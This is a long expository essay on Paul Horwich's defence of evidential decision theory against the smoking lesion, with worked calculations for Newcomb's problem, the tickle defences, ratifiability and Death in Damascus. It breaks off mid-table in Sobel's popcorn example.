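# Paul Horwich's defence of evidential decision theory against the smoking lesion

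## The smoking lesion as a counterexample to evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory is the view that a person should choose the act that would be the best news, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Its main rival, causal decision theory, is the view that a person should choose the act they expect to bring about the best results, ignoring whatever the act merely indicates. For most decisions, the same act is best on both views. Fastening a seat belt, for example, is good news about surviving the journey and also makes survival more likely. Critics of the evidential view have therefore looked for cases in which an act is a bad sign but does no harm, and the best known is the smoking lesion.

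Paul Horwich, a philosopher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended the evidential view against cases of this kind. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), he argued that familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute, because both theories normally lead to the same choice. He returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *Asymmetries in Time* (1987).

### The case

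Suppose that a lesion (in some versions a gene) causes people to smoke and also, by a separate route, causes lung cancer. Suppose too, contrary to fact, that smoking itself does no harm. A person who believes all this enjoys smoking a little, fears cancer a great deal, and does not know whether they have the lesion. The question is whether they should smoke.

People with the lesion smoke more often than people without it, so smoking is evidence of the lesion, and hence of future cancer. Evidential decision theory therefore seems to recommend giving up cigarettes, because abstaining is evidence against having the lesion. But abstaining cannot remove the lesion or lower the risk of cancer, so the person would lose the pleasure of smoking and gain only reassuring evidence.

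### Where the medical cases came from

Medical counterexamples have been part of the debate from the start. Robert Nozick's 1969 paper introducing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money, also included a story about an inherited disease. He retold it in 1974 in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S carried a dominant gene for a painful disease that kills in the middle thirties, and whoever inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. T did not have the gene. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to die young. Suppose he chooses baseball because choosing graduate school would show that S is probably his father. Nozick called this reasoning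 "perfectly wild". The son's choice can affect only his estimate of who his father is.

Nozick used this story to test the dominance principle, which tells a person to choose an act that turns out better than the alternatives in every possible state of the world. Without some restriction, the principle licenses bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that he had better not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or fail it. His argument is mistaken because studying affects whether he passes. One repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one supposes. Nozick had formulated this repair and then rejected it, because it would also forbid the son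 to reason that the academic life is better whoever his father is. In his view, the principle fails where acts influence the states, but not where they affect only our judgement about the states.

In May 1972 Robert Stalnaker, who had just come across Nozick's puzzle, wrote to David Lewis proposing a change to the definition of expected utility. In the letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), he remarked that "only an ostrich" would treat an act's evidential value as a reason for doing it. The letter also contains an early smoking case. A man gives equal credence to two explanations of the correlation between smoking and cancer. One is that smoking causes cancer. The other is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes together with a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker added that, if the genetic explanation is true, the man has no independent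 way of finding out whether he has the nervous disposition. Much of the later argument depends on whether a critic may stipulate this.

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, takes the genetic explanation from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 urged serious consideration of a gene that inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop bronchial cancer. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that tobacco companies promoted the same idea, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. Evidential decision theory, as its critics read it, implies that those people should have stopped anyway. Armendt's dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's problem among the well-known causal counterexamples.

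### The two formulas

Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) U(A and S)

where S ranges over the possible states of the world. U(A and S) measures how good it would be, by the person's own lights, to do A when S obtains. P(S | A) is the person's credence in S given A, that is, their degree of belief in S, expressed as a probability, on the supposition that they do A. The formula contains no causal vocabulary. Its defenders count this as a merit, since probability is a good deal better understood than causation.

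Stalnaker proposed to replace P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional: that S would obtain if the person were to do A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and gave the rival quantities separate names. An act's "value" is how welcome the news of it would be, and its "utility" is how well it serves the person's goals. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis then found ways to do without probabilities of conditionals. In Lewis's version, from 1981, the expected utility of an act is

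U(A) = Σ P(K) U(K and A)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the person cares about do, and do not, depend causally on what they do now. Skyrms instead let each K describe the causally relevant factors that lie outside the person's influence. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that the two versions assign acts the same utilities, given certain assumptions about objective chance.

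Both formulas are weighted averages, and they differ only in the weights. Jeffrey lets the weight of a state vary with the act under consideration. Lewis weights each causal hypothesis by the person's present credence in it, whatever the act. Lewis complained that evidential decision theory without this correction commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

### The smoker's numbers

Let smoking be worth 10 units and let cancer cost 1,000. The smoker's credence in the lesion is 0.5. On the supposition that they smoke it is 0.8, and on the supposition that they abstain it is 0.2. The probability of cancer is 0.5 with the lesion and 0.01 without it, whatever the person does. So there are two causal hypotheses to consider, and each act has an expected payoff under each:

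| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −490 | 0 |
| Abstain | −500 | −10 |

The figure of −490, for instance, is the pleasure of smoking (10) minus a one-in-two chance of losing 1,000. Applying the evidential weights gives:

- Smoke: 0.8 × (−490) + 0.2 × 0 = −392
- Abstain: 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × (−10) = −108

The causal weights are 0.5 throughout:

- Smoke: 0.5 × (−490) + 0.5 × 0 = −245
- Abstain: 0.5 × (−500) + 0.5 × (−10) = −255

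Abstaining wins by 284 units on the evidential calculation, and smoking wins by 10 on the causal one. The causal margin is the pleasure of smoking, and it stays at 10 for any credence in the lesion because smoking is better by 10 in both columns. The evidential margin depends on how strongly the act indicates the lesion. With these payoffs, abstaining wins once the lesion is a little over two percentage points more probable given smoking than given abstaining.

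The evidential values would also be the same if smoking caused cancer. Suppose there is no lesion and smoking itself raises the chance of cancer from 10.8% to 40.2%. The values of smoking and not smoking are again −392 and −108. Critics find this insensitivity hardest to accept, since whether cigarettes cause the disease or are merely correlated with it seems to be exactly what a smoker would want to know.

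The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are the person's credences about their own case. These may differ from the medical statistics, which describe a population and may leave out things the person knows about themselves. The counterexample works only if someone who knows what a deliberating smoker would ordinarily know still regards smoking as evidence of the lesion.

### Common causes

Two things can correlate without either causing the other if a third thing causes both. Jeffrey's treatment of Fisher's hypothesis gives an example in which 30% of people carry the bad form of the gene. Of these carriers, 90% smoke, against 50% of everyone else, and 20% get cancer, against 1% of everyone else. A group of 1,000 people will then have 620 smokers, 270 of them carriers, and 380 non-smokers, 30 of them carriers. About 9.3% of the smokers and 2.5% of the non-smokers can expect cancer. Smoking contributes nothing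 to this large gap, which arises only because a larger share of smokers are carriers.

Philosophers describe the role of the third factor with the notion of screening off. C screens off A from B when, once a person knows whether C holds, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. In symbols,

P(B | A and C) = P(B | C)

and the same equation holds with "not C" in place of C. A barometer makes a simple illustration. A drop in air pressure lowers the needle and also brings on a storm, so a falling needle is a good reason to expect rain. A meteorologist who has already measured the pressure by other means learns nothing more about the storm from the needle. Anyone without such a measurement still does.

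So a symptom is evidence only for people who lack certain other information. Several defenders of evidential decision theory have built on this point, notably in the tickle defence. According to this argument, people who know their own desires already have the evidence of the lesion that smoking would otherwise have given them.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the case that started the debate, has the same structure as the smoking lesion. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, or left the box empty if it predicted that they would take both. The person knows all of this.

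| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the person is 95% confident that the prediction is right, and that utility is proportional to money. The evidential value of taking one box is then 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and that of taking both is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking one box, as it would for any reliability above 50.05%. The causal calculation gives the opaque box's contents the same probability whichever act the person considers, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more.

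People who favour taking one box point out that those who take one nearly always leave with a million. People who favour taking both reply that the money is either in the opaque box or not, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both in either case. Neither argument has won general agreement. Nozick reports in Gardner that, of the first 148 letters *Scientific American* received from readers trying to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

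### Why critics turned to medicine

Newcomb's problem is a weak counterexample to evidential decision theory because many people agree with the theory's recommendation to take one box. The smoking lesion is a stronger one. As Schwarz (2021) observes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, intuitions about the boxes are notoriously divided, but almost everyone agrees that "don't smoke" would be the wrong advice. The medical case also needs no extraordinary predictor, only a correlation of a kind doctors regularly see and an explanation of it that a distinguished statistician once took seriously.

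Critics could then try to apply the same verdict to Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature of that problem is that an inferior act correlates with a good state it does nothing to promote. Abstaining from smoking is related in this way to a healthy genome, as taking one box is to the million. So if it is foolish to abstain for the sake of the good news, it looks foolish to take one box for the same reason.

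Nozick thought taking both boxes was the right choice, but he was wary of inferring this from the medical cases. He wrote that a resemblance to a clear case isn't enough to settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel has to explain why the hard case seems harder without appealing to anything that could justify a different choice. Horwich rejects an earlier premise, that evidential decision theory recommends abstaining in the medical cases, and he still recommends taking one box.

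## Why Horwich's evidentialist smokes but takes one box

Before Horwich, Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argued in 1981 and 1982 that evidential decision theory allows the smoker to smoke. Horwich keeps Eells's argument about the medical cases but rejects its extension to Newcomb's problem.

### Eells's tickle defence

Many philosophers who favoured taking both boxes concluded that the evidential theory should be rejected. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), agreed with them about the boxes but wanted to keep the theory. He argued that it leads to the same choices as causal decision theory, both in the medical cases and in Newcomb's problem, and that its formula therefore needs no causal notions.

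The simplest version of the argument, which Skyrms had discussed in 1980, gave the defence its name. Eells illustrates it in *A general defense of PMCEU*, a chapter of the same book (the initials stand for the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, his name for the evidential rule). A lesion causes both a high intake of cholesterol and hardening of the arteries, and a man who knows this is deciding whether to order eggs benedict. Suppose the lesion works by producing a distinctive tickle in the taste buds, and the man knows this too and can tell whether he has the tickle. He then knows whether he has the lesion before he orders. Ordering the eggs would give him no further evidence about his arteries, so he may as well have them.

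Most causes of behaviour produce no such tickle, and Eells's general argument relies on the person's own beliefs and desires instead. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist's reply, Armendt (1988) identifies three key ideas in the argument. Rational people's choices depend only on their beliefs, desires and deliberation, and they know this. They are also sufficiently aware of their beliefs and desires. And if they sometimes fail to do what they have chosen, their slips are not biased in a way that would restore the correlation. Together, these ideas imply that a hidden common cause can influence a choice only through things the person already knows about, so the choice gives them no further evidence about that cause. Armendt does not accept any of the three as an obvious requirement of rationality.

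Eells's 1982 argument also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. Eells and Sober defended the evidential theory without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986).

### The smoker who knows what they want

In Horwich's version of the strategy, the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. He argues that anyone who applies evidential decision theory must know their own credences and desires, because the calculation starts from them. They therefore already know whether they have the desire to smoke, so smoking would give them no further evidence of the lesion.

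The smoker from the earlier example can show how this works. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion have a strong desire to smoke, and 10% of people without it do. Of those with the desire, seven in eight smoke, and of those without it, one in eight. The lesion has no other influence on smoking. In symbols:

- P(desire | lesion) = 0.9 and P(desire | no lesion) = 0.1
- P(smoke | desire) = 7/8 and P(smoke | no desire) = 1/8

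The probability that someone with the lesion smokes is then 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, and for someone without the lesion it is 0.2. Since the smoker's credence in the lesion starts at 0.5, the probability of the lesion is also 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. These are the figures that made abstaining look better by 284 units.

Now let the smoker notice that they have the desire. Their credence in the lesion rises to 0.9 and stays there whether they suppose that they smoke or that they abstain. If they notice that they lack the desire, it falls to 0.1 and again stays put. The evidential values become:

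| | Desire known to be present | Desire known to be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −441 | −49 |
| Abstain | −451 | −59 |

For instance, smoking with the desire scores 0.9 × (−490) + 0.1 × 0 = −441. Smoking now wins by 10 in both columns, which is exactly its margin on the causal calculation. (The table keeps the pleasure of smoking at 10 throughout. Someone without the desire might get nothing out of a cigarette, in which case neither theory would give them a reason to smoke.)

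The earlier values of −392 and −108 are averages of these. Seven-eighths of smokers have the desire, and 7/8 × (−441) + 1/8 × (−49) = −392. Only one-eighth of abstainers have it, and 1/8 × (−451) + 7/8 × (−59) = −108. Abstaining looked better only because fewer abstainers have the desire, so comparing the averages doesn't help a person who already knows whether they have it.

However, the person must be almost certain that they have the desire. With these numbers, someone who is 99% sure still does about 15 units better by abstaining, on the evidential calculation, and smoking comes out ahead only once they are about 99.6% sure. Cancer matters so much more than the pleasure of a cigarette that even a little remaining evidence of the lesion can outweigh it.

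It therefore matters a good deal whether people who apply the theory must know their own beliefs and desires. Arif Ahmed, a later defender of the evidential theory, cites Horwich for the claim that they must. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz follows Ahmed in attributing this claim to Horwich, and calls it confused. On Schwarz's view, decision theory requires only that people choose an act that is best relative to the beliefs and desires they actually have, which they could do consistently without knowing what those are.

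Schwarz is right if the theory is a standard for judging choices. Horwich's claim is more plausible if the theory is a method for making choices, since nobody can calculate −441 without assigning numbers to the pleasure of smoking and the badness of cancer. Even then, the claim covers only desires that affect those numbers. If the lesion produced an urge that didn't change how much the person valued smoking, they would have to notice it in some other way, as the man in Eells's example notices his tickle.

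### Why familiar cases do not settle the dispute

If the argument works, almost everyone's intuition about the smoking lesion is correct but doesn't support causal decision theory, because the evidential theory agrees with it. Horwich thinks the same is true of familiar decisions in general, so intuitions about them cannot show which theory is true.

This defence blocks the argument from medicine to Newcomb's problem, because an evidentialist who smokes still accepts good news as a reason for acting. They smoke because, once they know what they want, abstaining would bring them no good news. But it doesn't favour the evidential theory over the causal theory, since a causal theorist can explain the same intuitions equally well.

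### Where Horwich leaves Eells

Eells thought self-knowledge would have the same effect in Newcomb's problem. The predictor bases its prediction on what sort of person the chooser is, so the chooser's beliefs and desires are a common cause of the prediction and the choice. A chooser who knows those beliefs and desires should then consider the million equally likely whether they take one box or both, which makes taking both worth $1,000 more.

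According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horwich rejects Eells's argument in chapter 11 of his book because a person may know that their choice comes from their beliefs and desires without knowing how. In particular, they may doubt that they choose by maximising expected utility. They would then learn something from their choice about how they make decisions, and so about what the predictor expected.

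Suppose, for example, that the predictor correctly identifies a person's way of deciding 95% of the time, and that people hardly ever act out of character. Someone who knows all their own credences and desires may still wonder whether they are the kind of person who takes one box or the kind who takes two. The evidential values, in dollars, are roughly:

| | Knows they are a one-boxer | Knows they are a two-boxer | Does not know which |
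|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 950,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Take both boxes | 951,000 | 51,000 | 51,000 |

In the first two columns, a rare lapse from character would be no evidence about the prediction, so taking both boxes wins, as Eells says. In the last column, the person learns which kind they are only by choosing, so taking one box, as Horwich does, wins easily.

The smoker may be just as unsure about how they make decisions, so why doesn't this bring back the original counterexample? One answer is that the lesion acts on desire alone. People who have it are no more likely than others to reason in any particular way, so learning how one reasons is no evidence about cancer. The predictor, by contrast, succeeds by detecting whatever settles the choice, including how the person reasons. But if a lesion changed how people reason, smoking would be bad news again, even for someone who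 knew their desires perfectly.

Eells replied before Horwich's paper was published. His *Causal Decision Theory* (1985) lists the paper as an unpublished manuscript from 1983, and by 1984 he had answered the objection with the dynamic tickle defence, in which people gain the missing self-knowledge while they deliberate.

Huw Price, who is also sympathetic to the evidential theory, reconciles the two theories differently. In his version of the medical case, which *Egan and Agents* retells, a state that precedes migraine makes people eat chocolate, which is itself harmless. Price questions whether a chocolate lover who is deciding what to eat can treat abstaining as evidence that no migraine is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that he made points similar to Eells's in 1986. Schwarz reports that by 1992 Price was claiming that anyone who thinks the contents of the opaque box depend evidentially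 on their choice must also think that they depend causally on it. If that is right, the theories cannot disagree about the boxes. Both recommend taking one if the dependence is real for the person choosing, and two if it isn't.

Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the work of Eells and Jeffrey as an attempt to bring the evidential theory closer to causal intuitions. Horwich does not attempt this in Newcomb's problem, where he thinks those intuitions are mistaken. Causal theorists grant that people who take one box end up richer, but answer that this unusual problem rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational, before meeting the predictor, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box would still be irrational.

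### Horwich's case against the causal theory

Since familiar cases don't favour either of the theories and people disagree about how many boxes to take, Horwich looks for other grounds for choosing between them. In his abstract, he rejects the causal approach because it is relatively complex, implies that in some situations every possible act would be irrational, contains an arbitrary bias about time, and separates what people ought to do from what they ought to hope for.

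**Complexity.** Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same value however one divides up the possible states of the world, but Lewis's works only if the states are hypotheses about what depends causally on what. Suppose the states in Newcomb's problem are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences of 0.95 and 0.05. Weighting the payoffs by those credences gives 950,000 for taking one box and 51,000 for taking two, whereas causal theorists think one should take two. Lewis has to exclude this division because whether the prediction is right depends on what the person does.

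Causal theorists can reply that the evidential theory also needs a restriction when it is put in the same form. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives both theories a single formula, which weights each state by the person's present credence in it. Evidentialists require the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theorists require causal independence. Other causal theorists, including Howard Sobel and James Joyce, have produced formulas that work for any division into states. The only remaining objection is that the causal theory uses the notion of causation and the evidential theory does not. That might decide between two theories that gave equally good advice, but the argument about the boxes is about whether they do.

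The standard example of a situation in which every act is irrational is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. A man in Damascus has learned that Death plans to meet him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death is waiting in the other city. Death is good at predicting where he will be.

Suppose survival is worth 1 and dying 0, and Death predicts correctly 90% of the time. If the man starts out 60% confident that Death will be in Damascus, the causal theory gives 0.6 to leaving and 0.4 to staying, so he decides to leave. But once he is sure he is going to Aleppo, he should be 90% confident that Death will be there, and now staying scores 0.9 and leaving 0.1. Whichever city he settles on, the other then scores higher on the causal theory. On the evidential theory both acts score 0.1 from the start, so he may do either.

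Armendt's reply to a related objection would deny that this makes both acts irrational. He holds that a correct choice is one that maximises causal expected utility given the person's credences when they choose. It is pleasant if they would remain happy with the choice afterwards, but rationality doesn't require it. Armendt was discussing a problem with three options, only one of which a person would remain happy with, and he denied that they must always choose that one. If he is right, the lack of such an option in Damascus doesn't show that every choice there is wrong. On this view, the man who is 60% confident that Death will be in Damascus may rationally leave, provided that he hasn't yet learned anything from his own decision. The reply is harder to accept if he has, because he then sets off believing that he would be much safer at home.

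Suppose the predictor watched the person choose, misreading the choice 5% of the time, and filled the opaque box an hour later. The payoffs and conditional probabilities would be the same as before, but causal decision theory would now recommend taking one box. Its recommendation changes because the box is filled after the choice instead of before it, which looks arbitrary to an evidentialist.

A causal theorist can answer that the difference lies in causation, and that Lewis's formula doesn't mention time. If choosing one box could cause the money to have been there already, the causal theory would recommend taking one box. The theory also doesn't count all evidence about the future when evaluating an act. The smoker's cancer lies in the future, yet the theory gives no weight to what smoking indicates about it.

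This leaves open why causation should run from earlier to later, and why that should matter to someone making a decision. In *Asymmetries in Time*, Horwich himself offers to explain why people can influence the future and not the past, so he can hardly think the difference is unreal. His objection must be that the difference is no reason to ignore evidence about the past. In *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes offers an account on which the bias is not arbitrary, because when people deliberate properly, their decisions never count as evidence for anything they might want to be true of the past. Causal relations match the evidential relations that people need when they decide on one thing in order to achieve another. Fernandes thus answers the charge of arbitrariness by denying that the choice is evidence about the earlier prediction, whereas Horwich's case for taking one box depends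 on the choice being such evidence.

Causal theorists think they ought to take both boxes. Before choosing, though, even they should hope to learn that they will take only one, because this would be strong evidence that they will get the million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents this as a disadvantage of the causal view, whose supporters must accept that rational people sometimes pass over an act they find more desirable. Evidentialists think people should always choose the act they would most like to learn they are going to perform.

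Armendt accepts the separation. He distinguishes an act's "news value" from its "act value" and grants that Jeffrey's theory measures news value correctly. The two usually agree, but when they don't, he thinks a person should go by act value. Lewis's complaint about managing the news relies on the same distinction.

Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, suggests another way for a causal theorist to respond. He argues that causal and evidential maximisers would hope for different things in some problems where the act is someone else's, or where there is no act at all. He thinks this matters if a good theory of choice should fit with a good theory of what to want to be true. A causal theorist who agreed could revise the theory of hoping to match the theory of choice, and would then not have to defend a difference between them. But they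 would have to explain why someone about to open the opaque box shouldn't hope for whatever makes a million dollars most likely.

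## Causal theorists' objections and the attempted repairs

If evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice to people who know their own desires, causal decision theory may be superfluous. Armendt wrote partly to answer that charge, and other causal theorists had been attacking the tickle defence since 1981. Most criticised the defence in general, some before Horwich's paper appeared, but their objections also apply to his treatment of the smoker. Horwich himself raised a further objection, against Eells.

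### People who do not know their own desires

In 1981, Lewis conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational person, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a theory of choice should also advise people who fall short of this. Huttegger quotes him on the "partly rational agent", who may still face a moderate version of Newcomb's problem. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence this person's choices, or the person may not know before acting exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are.

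Eells was sympathetic to this objection. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his remark that a decision theory should ideally apply to "less sophisticated agents". Horwich instead answers that nobody could apply the theory without knowing their own credences and desires, which would put such agents outside its scope.

This answer fails if, as Schwarz holds, people can maximise expected utility without knowing their utilities. Suppose the original smoker has the desire to smoke but doesn't know it. The smoker's actual credences and desires still fix the evidential values at −392 for smoking and −108 for abstaining, even if the smoker could not report any of the numbers behind them. By the evidential standard the smoker ought to abstain, and may well do so simply because they find the prospect of abstaining more welcome. Schwarz points out that the axioms behind Jeffrey's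 theory, which constrain a person's preferences, do not imply that the person knows their own beliefs and desires.

Horwich's claim therefore shows at most that this smoker couldn't calculate what the theory recommends. The critics' complaint is about the recommendation.

Huttegger's better reply is that the causal theory is demanding too. Using it means weighing hypotheses about what depends causally on what, which many people would do badly. He thinks one should compare the best version of each theory, as used by someone able to use it. But Lewis's smoker may have good causal beliefs. They know that abstaining won't help, and according to the evidential theory, they should still abstain.

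Huttegger also borrows Stalnaker's 1996 remark that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. A smoker's credences might then reflect a desire that the smoker could not put into words. Lewis's worry would then apply to fewer people, though perhaps not many fewer. A little uncertainty is enough to raise it, because someone who is 99% sure of having the desire still scores better by abstaining.

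For a time Jeffrey favoured a revised theory that avoids the problem. He called a choice ratifiable if, supposing one has finally decided on it, no alternative has a higher evidential value, and he proposed that people make ratifiable choices. If the lesion influences the smoker's decision but nothing that happens afterwards, and people nearly always do what they have decided, then supposing a decision to smoke makes the credence in the lesion 0.8, whether the person goes on to smoke or abstain. Supposing a decision to abstain makes it 0.2 for both acts.

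| | Supposing a decision to smoke | Supposing a decision to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −392 | −98 |
| Abstain | −402 | −108 |

Only smoking is ratifiable, and the smoker can work this out without knowing whether they have the desire. But by 1983 Jeffrey no longer thought the ratifiability rule always gave the right answer, because van Fraassen had described a case in which failing to carry out a decision is itself evidence. The rule would not have helped Horwich anyway, since it rules out taking one box. If one has decided to take one box, the million is 95% likely to be there whatever one then does, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

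### A lesion that also acts outside desire

Knowing about the desire makes smoking uninformative about the lesion only if the lesion has no other influence on smoking. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter criticised the tickle defence in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Armendt and David Papineau with the point that screening off does not always make the evidential theory agree with the causal one.

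Suppose that, as before, 900 of 1,000 people who have the desire and know it also have the lesion. This time, the lesion also affects smoking in some other way, so that 95% of those with both the lesion and the desire smoke, compared with 60% of those with the desire alone.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 855 | 60 | 93.4% |
| Abstain | 45 | 40 | 52.9% |

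The evidential values are:

- Smoke: 0.934 × (−490) + 0.066 × 0 ≈ −458
- Abstain: 0.529 × (−500) + 0.471 × (−10) ≈ −269

The evidentialist again abstains, despite knowing exactly what they want, because abstaining comes out nearly 190 units ahead. On the causal calculation, smoking is still better by 10 units. The evidentialist would abstain even if the lesion had a much weaker influence on smoking. If 88% of those with both the lesion and the desire smoked, compared with 85% of those with the desire alone, abstaining would still come out about two units ahead on the evidential calculation.

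Horwich's best reply is to ask what this other influence is. If it produces a feeling, such as restlessness in a room without cigarettes, the smoker can notice that feeling and take it into account along with the desire. If it interferes between the decision and the act, it is doubtful that smoking is an option the person is choosing. Ahmed later answers van Fraassen's version of the case similarly.

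The lesion might also change how people get from their desires to a decision. Eells assumed that a rational person would not believe this of themselves. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, quotes a passage in which Eells says that the person expects whatever made them rational, such as their training and genetic make-up, to overwhelm any such effect. This expectation is reasonable for many people and many lesions, but someone with good evidence that carriers smoke more than other people with equally strong cravings would have some reason to doubt it.

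Horwich's defence permits smoking if the lesion leads people to smoke only through things they can detect. The ordinary judgement that quitting would be pointless doesn't seem to depend on this condition. People make it as soon as they hear that smoking is harmless, without asking how the lesion leads anyone to smoke.

### Finding out how one decides

Horwich himself objected to Eells that people may know what they want without knowing how their wants lead to a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents Eells's *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (1984) as the answer to this objection. Huttegger treats the same paper as a response to Brian Skyrms's 1982 criticism of the tickle defence.

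The new defence, the dynamic tickle defence, treats deliberation as a process with feedback. As Sobel describes it, a person calculates the value of each act, begins to lean towards one of them, and treats this leaning as new evidence. They then recalculate, adjust the leaning, and repeat until nothing changes. Eells held that by then their acts would no longer be evidence about anything the acts could not affect.

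Someone facing the two boxes may not know how they make decisions. At first, the expected value of taking one box is $950,000 and that of taking both is $51,000, so they lean towards taking one. This leaning is a sign that they are a one-boxer, and hence that the predictor has put the million in the box. If the leaning reveals everything that the act itself would reveal, the million is now about as likely whichever act they choose, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. They don't need to know beforehand how they decide, because they can learn it by observing their own deliberation.

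However, the leaning has to reveal more than which act is likely. Suppose the original smoker becomes 90% confident that they will smoke. Their credence in the lesion rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, but it is still 0.8 on the supposition that they smoke and 0.2 on the supposition that they abstain. Schwarz makes this point against a similar suggestion of Ahmed's. Smoking remains bad news until the smoker is certain to smoke, and then the evidential value of abstaining is undefined. Eells's argument works only if people learn about their motives as they deliberate.

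Skyrms showed that the defence can fail. In his model, people move towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. As they become certain of either act, the gap between the probability of the million given taking one box and its probability given taking both shrinks to zero. With the usual Newcomb payoffs, taking one box has the higher value whenever this gap is more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points.

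Let *x* be the person's credence that they will take both boxes, and suppose that the gap is 3.6*x*(1 − *x*). Someone who starts undecided, at *x* = 0.5, faces a gap of 0.9 and moves towards one box. The gap narrows as *x* falls, but doesn't reach 0.001 until *x* is about 0.0003. If *x* fell any lower, taking both would look better and they would move back. They end up about 99.97% sure of taking one box and, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". They would end up certain of taking both only if they started out more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

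An evidentialist smoker who began deliberating without knowing their desires could get stuck in the same way, almost sure of abstaining, but Horwich's smoker avoids this because they already know about the desire.

Eells replied that people also feel some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the preferences evidential decision theory uses, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear that urgency favours taking two boxes, since someone in a hurry who is 99.97% sure of taking one box would presumably do so.

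Huttegger changes a different part of the model. He lets the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, however likely each act has become. The numbers might develop like this:

| Million, given one box | Million, given both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 950,000 | 51,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 600,000 | 401,000 |
| 50.05% | 49.95% | 500,500 | 500,500 |
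| 50% | 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |

In Skyrms's model, a person who reaches the third row stops, because the acts are equally good. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, since the acts are still evidence about the box and further thought may reveal more. His deliberator can lean towards one box for most of the process and then lean the other way.

Deliberation must remove practically all of the evidence that the choice provides, and Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. It may fail if a person believes that the predictor knows more about how they decide than they do themselves. He says that such a person does not expect to act with "integrity", which means choosing purely on the basis of one's credences, desires and accepted decision rule. He finds this position uncomfortable but not irrational.

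So Horwich's objection still holds in the cases he had in mind. Some causal theorists would even build it into the puzzle. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires that nothing the chooser knows, including their first inclination and how far their deliberation has got, should change how likely they think the prediction is to be right, given what they choose. Neal argues that a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns and present-day technology could meet this condition while being far from perfect. He thinks people should take both boxes, but he agrees with Horwich, against Eells, that the choice can remain evidence to the end of deliberation.

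### When neither act is better in every case

In both the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, one act is better whatever the hidden facts are, so evidential and causal decision theory must agree once the acts stop being evidence about those facts. Sobel's 1986 paper describes a problem in which the better act depends on the hidden facts.

A man at the cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a message, too briefly to notice, if and only if there is popcorn, and that he is suggestible enough to go if and only if the message influences him. Going would therefore be an excellent sign that there is popcorn. Finding popcorn is worth 10 and a wasted trip −10. Staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. His credence that there is popcorn is 0.05, but 0.95 given that he goes and 0.01 given that he stays.

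| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 | −9 |
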